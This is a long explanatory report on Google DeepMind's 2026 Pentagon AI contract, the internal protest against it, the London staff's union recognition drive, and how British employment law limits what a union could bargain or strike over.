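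Hassabis has argued more broadly that AI companies need to work with democratic governments if democratic values are to prevail. Turner replies that Google could accept this and still sell the Pentagon some uses of its models but not others. He also objects to relying on the word "lawful" when the government decides what it covers. The administration has maintained, for instance, that it was lawful to kill more than 150 people on boats off Venezuela.

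It is reasonable to argue that elected governments, not a technology company's staff, should decide how an army fights, but the argument would be stronger if Congress had set rules for military AI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found that legislators had made little progress by late April, although campaigners hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill.

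### Turner's attempt to change the terms from inside

Turner had spent the two months before the deal trying to stop or improve it. His campaign began in January 2026, when immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis and he then learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He first looked for a way to end those sales. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he turned to preventing a similar contract at Google.

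Turner thought that another mass petition would fail, because Google had already ignored a large one about immigration enforcement and had learned to deal with such tactics. He also doubted that the resignation of 100 ordinary research engineers would help. In his view, a few people who are very hard to replace drive progress in AI, so a threat to resign from just one of them might be enough. This is Hirschman's threat of exit, concentrated in a single person. Turner settled on Dean, who co-led the Gemini project and had publicly criticised autonomous weapons.

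Turner first gathered support for Dean. On 26 February he posted an appeal in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote privately to people who had reacted and, with some friends, collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. The *New York Times* reported more than 100 signatures at the time, according to The Decoder. The newspaper may have counted earlier, since Turner says he gathered the signatures over a day or two.

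Turner also wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, since a general request for a better deal might produce one that only looked better. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system. The terms would have ruled out uses such as targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while allowing others such as missile defence.

Turner proposed a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise Google on military contracts. Turner gave two seats to Google Cloud and capped any delay at ten days, so that the sales side would have less reason to object. Pichai could still have overruled the body, but the decision would then have appeared in an annual report to all of Google's AI employees, which would have made it harder to sign a bad contract quietly.

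On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean in California and suggested that he head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has declined to describe the rest of the conversation.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not reply to his first message. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. He wrote again to the senior staff, pointing out that the Pentagon had set a deadline in July for its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He heard nothing more before Google signed.

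Outsiders can check some of this. Turner has published a general version of the proposal, Dean's name is on the court brief, and the *New York Times* reported both the petition and the Pentagon's hesitation. Turner is the only source for the exchanges with Hassabis and the policy staff, the praise from unnamed legal experts, and the claim that senior managers had assured him Google would never sign such a deal. He concedes that the silence may have had a legitimate reason he did not know about.

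Turner's most serious charge, and his least well supported, is that Dean could have stopped the deal but never threatened to resign over it. He reasons that such a threat would have produced at least one binding restriction. But Pichai might have refused to give in, or decided that losing Dean was less dangerous than angering the government. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Google could have insisted on them only by giving up the contract. Dean left in August, and Turner added a note welcoming his departure, but no public evidence connects it with the Pentagon.

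Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, did not join another lab, and published his account the following month. René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security, also resigned over the deal, saying that management had "lost its moral compass", as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work. Wang (2026), in a Chinese account of the BBC's report, also includes Google's response that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently under its AI principles; the resignations did not change the contract.

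### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The Next Web attributes much of the difference to money. Maven was worth a few million dollars, which Google could easily give up, while the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions. But the individual contracts are still small for a company of Google's size. OpenAI's original Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. If money explains the decision, the prospect of future government business mattered more than the fee for this contract.

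Fear of the government probably mattered more. In 2018 Google lost some goodwill in Washington by dropping Maven. By 2026 it had just seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from the whole defence industry, which Anthropic says cost it billions of dollars. Google had more to lose, with far larger government sales and antitrust cases pending. Neither of the main court rulings on the blacklisting had come by April, so Google could not count on winning a similar case.

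But Google had moved towards military work well before that threat. It kept Nimbus in 2024 despite protests, while its weapons pledge was still in force, and it removed the pledge a year before the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon's pressure helps to explain why Google signed in April, but not why employees had already lost the arguments over Nimbus and the pledge.

It also doesn't explain why Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's. Both companies negotiated with the same Pentagon, and OpenAI did so in the week Anthropic was punished. One difference is that OpenAI's customers and staff protested loudly and in public, and the company went back for stricter surveillance terms within days. Google's deal attracted much less attention, even among its employees. Public embarrassment may therefore have led to better wording at OpenAI, though the company could also have had more to offer or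 bargained harder.

Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs for employees' loss of leverage, much as Tan and Redwine do, and adds that managers hope AI can replace some engineers. She says Google also learned from Maven and shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder for colleagues to find one another. Her account fits the drop in signatures from about 4,000 in 2018 to perhaps 1,000 in 2026, when the workforce was much larger.

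The weaker job market is a less convincing explanation at DeepMind, where researchers can easily find work elsewhere. But Anthropic was the only other large lab that offered a clear alternative for researchers who wanted to leave over the Pentagon contract. OpenAI and xAI had both accepted "all lawful" use before Google did. Google's managers could also easily reply that, because of these competitors' decisions, the military would have powerful AI whether or not Google supplied it.

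The contracts also differed. In 2018 Google only had to let an agreement expire, and employees had months to campaign while it ran. They could also say what they objected to, since they knew that Maven analysed drone footage. The 2026 contract covers any lawful use of a general-purpose model, on networks that Google can't see into. Employees may never learn that the military has used Gemini to choose a target, so they may have no particular project to refuse.

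The abandoned drone contest suggests that Google's own reviewers could still stop a project that was plainly about weapons. But a contract for "any lawful government purpose" needs their approval only once, before anyone knows what the uses will be. Early in May, DeepMind staff in London who were seeking union recognition asked for the return of the weapons pledge and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

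## The union drive at Google DeepMind in London

DeepMind's London staff began organising about a year before Google signed its classified Pentagon contract. They want Google to recognise two British unions jointly: the Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose branch for technology staff is United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), and Unite, one of the country's largest unions. Google has refused to recognise them voluntarily. In November 2026 the unions took their case to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. In early December staff were expecting a ballot but had no date.

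### How the campaign began

The two unions first worked together at Google over job cuts. After mass layoffs in early 2023, an organising committee of British employees delivered letters of concern with hundreds of signatures. CWU's campaign page *Google Workers* credits the committee with making Google meet the legal minimum for redundancies.

In August 2024 the unions launched a joint campaign for recognition across Google's UK workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists employees' complaints about layoffs, reorganisations, pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures, but none about military contracts.

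Supporters could sign Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* without their managers finding out. In it, the unions promised to share names only with the CAC or with Acas, the public body that mediates between employers and workers, so that officials could check the level of support.

The unions also applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). Its record of the case, *CAC Outcome* (2025), is dated 21 November 2025 and names Unite, the CWU and Google UK Limited as the parties. The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union. The same two unions made a separate application for DeepMind staff a year after this one.

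Interest in a union at DeepMind grew after February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. An anonymous employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that Google had made the change without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team. Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change, but by this account Google ignored it. Staff were already uneasy about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

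In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the CWU. According to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind UK Team Reportedly Seeks to Unionize*, the newspaper's sources were three people involved in the effort, and at least five employees had resigned. Tech Monitor, citing the same report, said that about 300 people had been involved in discussions, so the figure is better evidence of interest than of membership. DeepMind had roughly 2,000 UK employees at the time, of whom 300 would be about 15%.

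### The members' vote and the letter to Google

A year later, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) dates the vote to April, while the CWU placed it in early May.

Only union members took part in the vote, although The Next Web's report that DeepMind's UK workers had "voted 98 per cent to unionise" makes it sound as if the whole workforce did. Beatrice Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that no vote had taken place among DeepMind employees in general. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

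The CWU announced only the percentage in favour, 98%, and not the number of votes, which would be more informative. Ullah (2026), in *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*, wrote that "hundreds" had voted to unionise. If 300 members voted, for example, 98% would be 294 people, less than a third of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions wanted to represent.

The unions' letter asking for recognition became public on 5 May 2026. It was addressed to Debbie Weinstein, Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland, and gave the company ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks. If it did neither, the unions would start the legal process for compulsory recognition. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, wrote that he hoped this would "not prove necessary", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise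 over IDF and US military tech*.

Google DeepMind confirmed that Google UK had received the letter. "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize," a spokesperson told Beatrice Nolan. The spokesperson called the request a standard process in its very early stages, and said the company had always valued constructive dialogue with employees and would stay focused on "creating a positive and successful workplace". CWU members had voted to request recognition, but the workforce as a whole had not voted on it.

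### What staff want

The staff's broadest demand, which goes well beyond weapons, is that Google stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. One employee told Computer Weekly that managers had repeatedly described the work as purely administrative, but that even administrative help made what the employee called the genocide of Palestinians cheaper and more efficient. Google has shown no sign of agreeing to the demand. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said in April that the company was proud to provide AI services "in support of national security", as quoted in WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*.

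This demand may also divide people who dislike the present contracts. Alex Turner's proposed terms for the Pentagon deal, for example, would have allowed missile defence. An employee with similar views could support a union but think this demand goes too far.

Staff also want Google to restore the weapons pledge, including its limits on surveillance. This would be easier to grant, since the pledge was Google's own earlier policy. But Google took on the Nimbus contract while the pledge was in force, so restoring the pledge would not necessarily end the work with Israel.

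The organisers have also asked for an independent ethics body. They have not said publicly who would appoint its members or whether it could block a contract. If it could not, it would resemble the advisory panel Turner proposed, which Pichai could have overruled. One researcher told Beatrice Nolan that staff might seek a role in ethics reviews or in decisions about releasing AI systems, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

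According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, staff want a collective agreement that gives them the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Someone who objected to a project could then refuse to work on it without having to leave DeepMind. If enough people refused the same project, Google might also struggle to staff it.

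But the right would be hard to use in much of DeepMind's work. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork noted that modern AI models can be useful for purposes their engineers never intended. A researcher might improve how Gemini understands video so that it can answer questions about cookery lessons. The same improvement might help an army analyse drone footage, but the researcher would have had no military project to refuse. The employee concluded that individual caution is not enough and that staff need political means, including agreements under British employment law.

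The last demand is for assurances about layoffs that automation makes possible. An employee told WIRED that staff want these assurances and more openness about how customers use Google's AI. The layoffs demand was not on the list the CWU gave most reporters in May, but a ZNetwork article also described it as a subject for negotiation.

Employees also want job security, though there is no immediate threat to their jobs. Steinhorn reported that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years and was more worried about people leaving. Employees told her they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. Job security is the most traditional of the demands, and it could appeal to colleagues who have no objection to military contracts.

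### The threat of research strikes

When the letter became public, the campaign also raised the possibility of protests and research strikes. In a research strike, staff would stop only work they expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

Beatrice Nolan, citing the CWU, described research strikes as part of the campaign. Computer Weekly and Ullah reported only that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them. No research strike had been reported by early December. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union before she resigned, told Steinhorn that she was not saying "we are close to a strike".

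Liguori still thought the threat gave staff power, because systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance. That argument supports a full strike better than a research strike, in which staff could keep maintaining existing products. Managers might also have trouble telling a research strike from research that hadn't worked. Google could move some of the work to colleagues elsewhere, since DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe.

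### Organising without named leaders

The employees running the campaign have kept their names out of the press. Two of them told Steinhorn that they had taken some inspiration from a "faceless" student movement in Serbia, which had no single leader. Others asked reporters for anonymity because they feared retaliation or had no permission to speak. The person most often quoted by name is Chadfield, who works for the CWU, not Google.

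Anonymity protects people who may need a reference or a promotion, and it gives management no leader to discredit. But it also makes it harder for undecided colleagues to judge who is speaking for them, and a campaign is easier to dismiss as the work of outsiders when its only public face is a union official. The organisers couldn't stay anonymous to everyone, since several of them had to meet DeepMind's human resources staff face to face once talks began.

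### Google's refusal and the Acas talks

Google refused voluntary recognition in a letter to Chadfield on 19 May and confirmed the decision publicly the next day. A spokesperson said it had declined the request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but had offered to meet the unions through Acas, "a standard next step". Google said it continued to value "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

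In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU presented the same letter as progress. The union welcomed the offer of discussions, called them a historic first and predicted a formal ballot of staff in the coming months. It also said unprecedented numbers of DeepMind employees had joined recently, but gave no figure.

Google's offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could agree to extend. The unions could not seek compulsory recognition until the talks had failed. The first meeting was on Wednesday 1 July, about two weeks after the original period was due to end, so the two sides had presumably agreed to extend it.

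Union officers, DeepMind employees, a mediator and representatives of DeepMind's human resources department attended the meeting, but no senior DeepMind executive did. Khalili (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* that Chadfield called the meeting "a time-wasting exercise" and said negotiations had stalled. Chadfield accused Google of offering "no concessions whatsoever", but accepted that both sides would have to make some.

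DeepMind denied that the talks had stalled. Its spokesperson Al Verney said that the first step was to define whom the unions wanted to represent, that everyone had agreed what to do next, and that the "appropriate representatives" had attended.

An employee read out a letter from colleagues who supported the union. They complained that DeepMind had treated its workers as "a problem handed off to HR" instead of having a meaningful conversation with them. Several people with knowledge of the meeting told Khalili that the human resources representatives interrupted the reading twice.

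The colleagues also accused Google of suppressing discussion at work. They said it had closed or altered internal chat spaces and stopped staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. They also said human resources had reprimanded people who tried to get round the restrictions. An employee who helped to write the letter said Google was trying to intimidate staff. Verney replied that DeepMind would continue constructive engagement and open dialogue with employees, who had various other ways to share their views.

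It is not unusual for human resources staff to handle a first meeting about recognition, and the two sides did need to agree on the bargaining unit. But these employees mainly wanted to discuss military contracts, which none of the company's representatives at the meeting could change. The claims about internal chat are harder to assess because they come from people campaigning for the union, though they resemble Laura Nolan's account of Google closing mailing lists after the Maven protest.

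Further meetings did not satisfy the staff either. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind at first argued that unions were undemocratic. Steinhorn thought this was plainly wrong, because a union negotiates for everyone it covers. A more reasonable version of the objection is that a recognised union would also speak for non-members who might support the military contracts.

According to the employees, DeepMind later relied on the legal argument that a union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. If that argument is correct, the unions could win recognition and still have no legal means of making Google discuss their main demands.

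The same employees described management as "timid" about opposing the union. They thought bad publicity might be the reason, particularly after Liguori publicly resigned over the lack of human oversight in military contracts and revealed that DeepMind's employment agreement banned criticism for life. Their description is hard to reconcile with the earlier complaints of intimidation, unless Google changed its approach between the summer and December.

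### Another union gains access

In early November Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, talk to the company's UK employees in person and online and hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. Prospect represents professional and technical staff. Stan reported that it hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition of its own, which would give it a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI.

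Google made the agreement after a new legal right for unions to enter workplaces took effect on 30 October, so it does not mean that the company had become more willing to bargain. Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Google said it had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve the "respectful, direct dialogue" it already had with staff.

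The access agreement lets Prospect recruit members but does not oblige Google to negotiate with it. Employees interested in a union now have more than one to choose from. Prospect is also asking for a say over AI, but reports of its plans do not mention ending military contracts.

### The application of 12 November

On Thursday 12 November the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) on behalf of DeepMind staff. The unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Google would have to respect the result. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report.

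Chadfield said staff felt that Google had ignored them and minimised their problems. He said managers had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

Google DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union. He said it had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed", had acted in good faith and communicated openly with employees and the unions from the outset, and would keep taking part constructively.

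On the day of the application, the organisers emailed all UK staff asking them to vote in the ballot, which they expected in the coming months. "We want a union, we want collective bargaining," they wrote, and they also asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They hoped that employees at the London offices of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic would follow their example. Chadfield had said in May that workers at other frontier labs were already asking the CWU for help.

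### How many people the union would represent

Reports of the campaign use several figures that are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 | London staff reported to be seeking CWU membership in April 2025 | Slashdot |
| 98% | Share in favour when CWU members at DeepMind voted in 2026 | CWU |
| About 1,000 | Staff in "product-focused roles" whom the November application would cover | Bot Mutiny |
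| 1,200 | DeepMind employees in London for whom the union would negotiate | Steinhorn |
| About 2,000 | All DeepMind staff in the UK in April 2025 | Tech Monitor |
| About 7,000 | All Google staff in the UK, including DeepMind | Muvija M |

Bot Mutiny says the 1,000 staff would qualify for union membership if the application succeeds. But they can already join a union, and many have, so the figure makes more sense as the size of the bargaining unit.

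The difference between 1,000 and 1,200 may just be rounding, since the CWU referred to "over 1,000 workers" in May. But the two reports also describe the group differently. Steinhorn counts the whole London office, while the phrase "product-focused roles" suggests that the application excludes some people.

If the bargaining unit covers engineers who work on Gemini but excludes some research scientists, the union would not bargain for some of the employees who are hardest to replace. Those scientists could still join the union and support a campaign, but any collective agreement might not apply to them. DeepMind said in July that the talks had started with the question of which roles the unit should include, and the public reports do not show how the two sides answered it.

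### Staff who oppose the union

Hewett's statement is the clearest public sign that some employees oppose the union. He did not say how many there are or what they object to, and none of them has publicly argued against recognition. Their silence proves little, because employees who are happy with the present arrangements have less reason to contact a reporter than those who want change.

Questions from the unions' 2024 campaign for all Google UK staff give some idea of the doubts that organisers expected. Unite said employees were asking whether everyone in a role would have to receive the same pay, whether they would lose money or become unpopular by striking, and whether they could still raise problems directly with a manager. Others asked about the unions' links with political parties, or why they needed a union when Google already had an employee forum.

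Some of these concerns are especially relevant at DeepMind. A researcher who can negotiate a large individual pay rise may see little benefit in a collective one, and somebody with a good manager may not want a union official involved. Others may agree with Google that democratic governments should have access to strong AI. Without a survey or a ballot of the whole unit, nobody can tell whether such people are a small minority or outnumber the union's supporters.

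### The position in early December

By early December, no report had given a ballot date or said that the CAC had accepted the November application. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that London employees would be voting "soon". The organisers expected this too, but the CAC first has to decide whether they have enough support.

Steinhorn reports that the union would win a ballot if more people voted for it than against it. The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote. If 601 did, 301 votes would be enough to win, about the number of people reported to be interested in the CWU in April 2025. The organisers therefore don't need to persuade most of the office, although a narrow win on a low turnout would make it easier for Google to argue that the union's demands were not those of its staff.

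## What the law lets employees bargain over and protest about

British law can force Google to negotiate with DeepMind's staff, but only about pay, hours and holidays unless Google agrees to discuss more. US law, which covers most of OpenAI's employees, protects people who act together even without a union, provided their complaint concerns their own working lives. Both systems developed around disputes over wages and conditions, so neither clearly covers employees who mainly object to one of their company's customers.

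### How a British union wins compulsory recognition

The procedure is in Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* and applies to employers with at least 21 workers. The law firm Ashfords explains that a union can apply to the CAC only after it has asked the employer for recognition and any talks have failed. Google and the unions went through this stage after May 2026.

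The CAC first decides whether the application is admissible. At least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit must already belong to the union, or 120 people in a unit of 1,200. Unions that apply jointly, as the CWU and Unite have done, must also show that they will cooperate. An application normally fails if the employer already recognises another union for even one worker in the unit.

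The employer and the union then try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides if they cannot. It mainly considers whether the unit is compatible with effective management, but also looks at the workers' location, what they have in common and whether the unit would split the workforce into small fragments. In the year to March 2026, the CAC decided 13 units and accepted the union's version in nine, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

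A dispute at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, shows how long this can take. UTAW, the CWU's technology branch, wants one unit for all the foundation's UK staff. Safeguard Global, which formally employs them, wants to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff because of possible conflicts of interest. The union applied to the CAC on 6 August 2026 and passed the membership check two weeks later, but did not expect a decision on the unit until 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). At the same pace, DeepMind's staff would wait until late February 2027 for a decision on their unit, and the ballot would come after that.

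A union can ask for recognition without a ballot if more than half of the bargaining unit are members. The CAC must still hold one if it thinks a vote would be good for industrial relations, or if it has evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them. Unions won recognition without a vote in 16 cases in the year to March 2026, while the CAC held 11 ballots. The DeepMind unions have asked for a ballot, which suggests their members are still a minority of the unit.

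An independent person appointed by the CAC runs the secret ballot, normally within 20 working days of being appointed. The employer must give the CAC the names and addresses of everyone in the unit and let the union meet them in private. Neither side may pay for votes, threaten anyone or try to make people reveal how they voted. If an employer ignores an order to correct a breach of its duties, the CAC can recognise the union without a vote.

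If the union wins, the CAC declares it recognised, and the two sides try to agree on how to bargain, including who meets, how often and what happens when they disagree. If they can't agree, the CAC imposes a method, usually based on a standard one from 2000 that creates a joint negotiating body. An imposed method is legally binding, so a court could order Google to follow it. A union that loses generally has to wait three years before applying again for much the same bargaining unit.

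The employer can agree to recognition at any point in this process. In the year to March 2026, employers and unions reached 19 voluntary agreements after an application, so Google's refusal in May does not mean the case has to end in a vote.

### The rules in force when the unions applied

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made union recognition easier to win. The CAC's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) announced that the likely-support and 40% tests would end on 6 April 2026. The law firm Thorntons, writing in advance, listed the remaining recognition changes for 30 October, less than two weeks before the DeepMind application.

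| Rule | Before the changes | After the changes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members needed to apply | 10% of the unit | Still 10% | No change yet |
| Likely support | Union had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition | No test | 6 April |
| Winning a ballot | Majority of votes, and at least 40% of the whole unit | Majority of votes | 6 April |
| Size of the unit | Could grow after the application | Fixed when the CAC receives the application | 30 October |
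| Union access to staff | From the ballot stage | From the CAC's acceptance of the application | 30 October |
| Complaints of unfair practices | From the ballot stage, with proof of an effect on votes | From acceptance, with no proof of effect | 30 October |

The government can lower the membership requirement to as little as 2%, but has to consult first, according to Osborne Clarke.

If 720 people in a unit of 1,200 vote and 400 of them back the union, the union wins because it has more than half of the votes. Before April 2026 it would have lost, because it would also have needed the support of 40% of the unit, which is 480 people, or two-thirds of those who voted.

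Under the old rule, an employee who didn't vote could hurt the union as much as one who voted no, so an employer could benefit from a dull campaign and a low turnout. Opponents now have to vote to stop the union. The old rule had a sensible purpose, since without it the union in this example would bargain for 1,200 people with the express support of only a third of them. But it also let 320 opponents defeat 400 supporters because the remaining employees didn't vote.

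The unit's size is fixed at the application, so if DeepMind then recruited 200 people, they would neither count towards it nor vote, as Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition* explains. An employer can therefore no longer dilute the union's support by hiring, but the new staff would have no say over who bargains for them.

The new rules on unfair practices will be little help with the complaints DeepMind's organisers made in July about closed chat spaces and reprimands. The Department for Business and Trade's *Draft Code of Practice* (2026) does not cover campaigning before the CAC accepts an application. It also advises both sides to send their leaders to meetings so that "the right people are in the room". This advice is close to what the staff asked for in July, but it does not bind Google.

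### The right of access and Prospect's agreement

Google's agreement with Prospect came from a separate part of the 2025 Act, which lets a union ask for access to a workplace even if it has no members there. The right applies to employers with 21 or more workers, and the government's code suggests weekly access, according to CMS's *Trade union access rights*.

The employer can accept the request or negotiate over its terms. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives deadlines of 15 to 25 working days for the steps. If the two sides can't agree, the CAC can decide the terms, and the fines mentioned earlier apply to employers that defy it. Google agreed terms with Prospect, so the CAC did not have to set them.

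Prospect cannot use the access right to organise industrial action, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out. Google said the agreement builds on its work with "internal employee representative groups", according to Stan. Such groups can pass on complaints, but consulting them does not commit Google to collective bargaining.

Prospect would need about 700 members to seek compulsory recognition for all of Google's roughly 7,000 UK staff. If the CWU and Unite had already won recognition at DeepMind, Prospect's proposed unit could not include DeepMind staff.

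If Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for a group that included DeepMind employees before the CAC accepted the November application, that recognition could block the CWU and Unite. The 2025 Act closed a similar loophole, but only for deals with unions that are not independent of the employer, and Prospect is independent. Nothing suggests that Google or Prospect plans to do this.

### Pay, hours and holidays

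DeepMind's legal argument against bargaining over contracts and technologies, as employees described it to Steinhorn, is largely right about what the CAC can order. In the 2016 case *Method Decision*, the CAC reminded an employer and a union that its panel had to limit itself to "pay, hours and holidays".

But the law allows wider bargaining. The CAC's standard notice *Method Agreed* says that recognition also covers "any other matters agreed by the parties". Google could agree to negotiate over an ethics body or military contracts, with or without a CAC order. The unions would have to persuade it, perhaps by offering something in return or threatening bad publicity.

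Even on pay, Google would have to negotiate but would not have to agree. The pilots' union BALPA tested this duty in the High Court in 2015, when it accused the airline Jet2 of trying to make pay talks pointless. Madeline Stanley, a barrister, reports that the court found Jet2 had no duty to negotiate with any particular state of mind. It only had to discuss pay with the union before changing the pilots' contracts, and it had done so. An employer can therefore meet the duty even if it intends to refuse every demand.

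The same case led to a broader reading of "hours and holidays". Jet2 had refused to bargain over most aspects of its pilots' rosters. The High Court limited compulsory bargaining to core contractual terms, according to Lang and Bohm's *Trade Unions*. The Court of Appeal allowed the union's appeal in 2017, according to Employment Cases Update's summary, *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). Rosters determine when pilots work and when they are free, so they relate to hours and holidays whether or not a contract contains each rule about them.

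A recognised union at DeepMind could use the ruling to raise weekend work before a model launch, or bonuses tied to particular projects. It would be much harder to argue that a Pentagon contract relates to hours because employees spend time working on it. Employees spend time on everything a company does, so accepting that argument would make the limit to three subjects meaningless.

Recognition would not give staff a right to read the contract either. A recognised union can ask for information it needs for bargaining, and complain to the CAC if the employer withholds it. The CAC received 10 such complaints in the year to March 2026. But the right to information covers only subjects the union bargains over, and the 1992 Act exempts information whose disclosure would harm national security.

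Recognition would help more with the organisers' demand for assurances about automation and layoffs. An employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days has to consult a recognised union about ways to avoid them. Google could still go ahead, but only after explaining its plans and considering alternatives.

### Turning an ethical objection into an employment term

A right to refuse work on ethical grounds is easier to fit into employment law than a demand to end military contracts, because a written right to refuse would change each employee's terms of work. Without one, British employees who refuse a lawful and reasonable instruction normally risk discipline or dismissal.

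How the union words a proposal could affect whether Google has to discuss it. Suppose the union proposes that anyone who declines a weapons project keeps the same salary, bonus and share awards, and that managers find them other work. The union could argue that the promise about salary and bonus falls within compulsory bargaining because it relates to pay. Google could refuse to discuss the promise of other work because it concerns how managers allocate tasks. A court might also decide that the whole proposal is really about projects and that the union included pay only to get round the limit. The Jet2 ruling on pilots' rosters gives the union a respectable argument, but rosters are much more closely related to hours than a moral objection is to pay.

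Even if Google agreed, staff would need to make sure they could enforce the promise. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a binding contract unless it says in writing that it is, as Old Square Chambers' *Recognition and the law* (2020) explains. However, the agreement's terms can become part of each employee's own contract, which the employee can enforce in court.

Whether individual employees can enforce a collective agreement depends on what it promises. British Airways had agreed minimum cabin crew numbers with its unions and later reduced them. In Malone v British Airways (2010), the Court of Appeal held that individual crew members could not enforce the agreed numbers, partly because a few of them could then have disrupted the airline's flights. For a similar reason, Google employees probably could not enforce a promise that the company will not sell AI for weapons.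 They would have a better chance of enforcing a promise that no employee will lose pay for refusing weapons work, because Google would owe that pay to a particular person.

### Whether a strike against a military contract would be lawful

The CWU and Unite do not need recognition to call a strike. Calling a strike means persuading workers to break their contracts, and an employer could normally sue a union for that. The 1992 Act protects the union if it has held a proper ballot, given notice and called the strike over a "trade dispute". Since 25 August 2026 unions have been able to hold these ballots electronically or at the workplace as well as by post, according to the government's *Code of practice on industrial action ballots and notice to employers*.

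Under section 244 of the Act, a trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as employment terms, dismissals, the allocation of work, discipline or union recognition. A strike for recognition at DeepMind would clearly qualify, and one over planned layoffs almost certainly would. A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably would not, because the section does not list Google's choice of customers. The British company that employs DeepMind's staff also presumably did not sign the contract.

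The Court of Appeal considered a similar protest in BBC v Hearn (1977). Broadcasting staff had threatened to stop the satellite transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa because they opposed apartheid. The court ruled that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it might have become one if the staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

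DeepMind's organisers might be able to use this approach by demanding a right to refuse military work and striking if Google said no, but later law makes it less reliable. In 1982 Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn a dispute with no real connection to employment terms into a trade dispute just by asking for a suitable clause. Parliament also narrowed the definition of a trade dispute that year by changing "connected with" to "wholly or mainly".

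A more helpful precedent is P v NASUWT (2003), in which teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had readmitted. The House of Lords held that this was a trade dispute because it concerned what the teachers' jobs required them to do. By analogy, the unions' case would be stronger if managers had told particular researchers to adapt Gemini for targeting and those researchers had objected, and weaker if nobody in the London office worked on the contract. Managers may rarely give such a clear instruction, because most of DeepMind's research has many possible uses.

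If a court decided that a strike was mainly political, Google could get an order to stop it. Employees who went ahead would lose much of the protection against dismissal that lawful strikers have. According to Thorntons, new protection against punishments short of dismissal for industrial action was due on 30 October.

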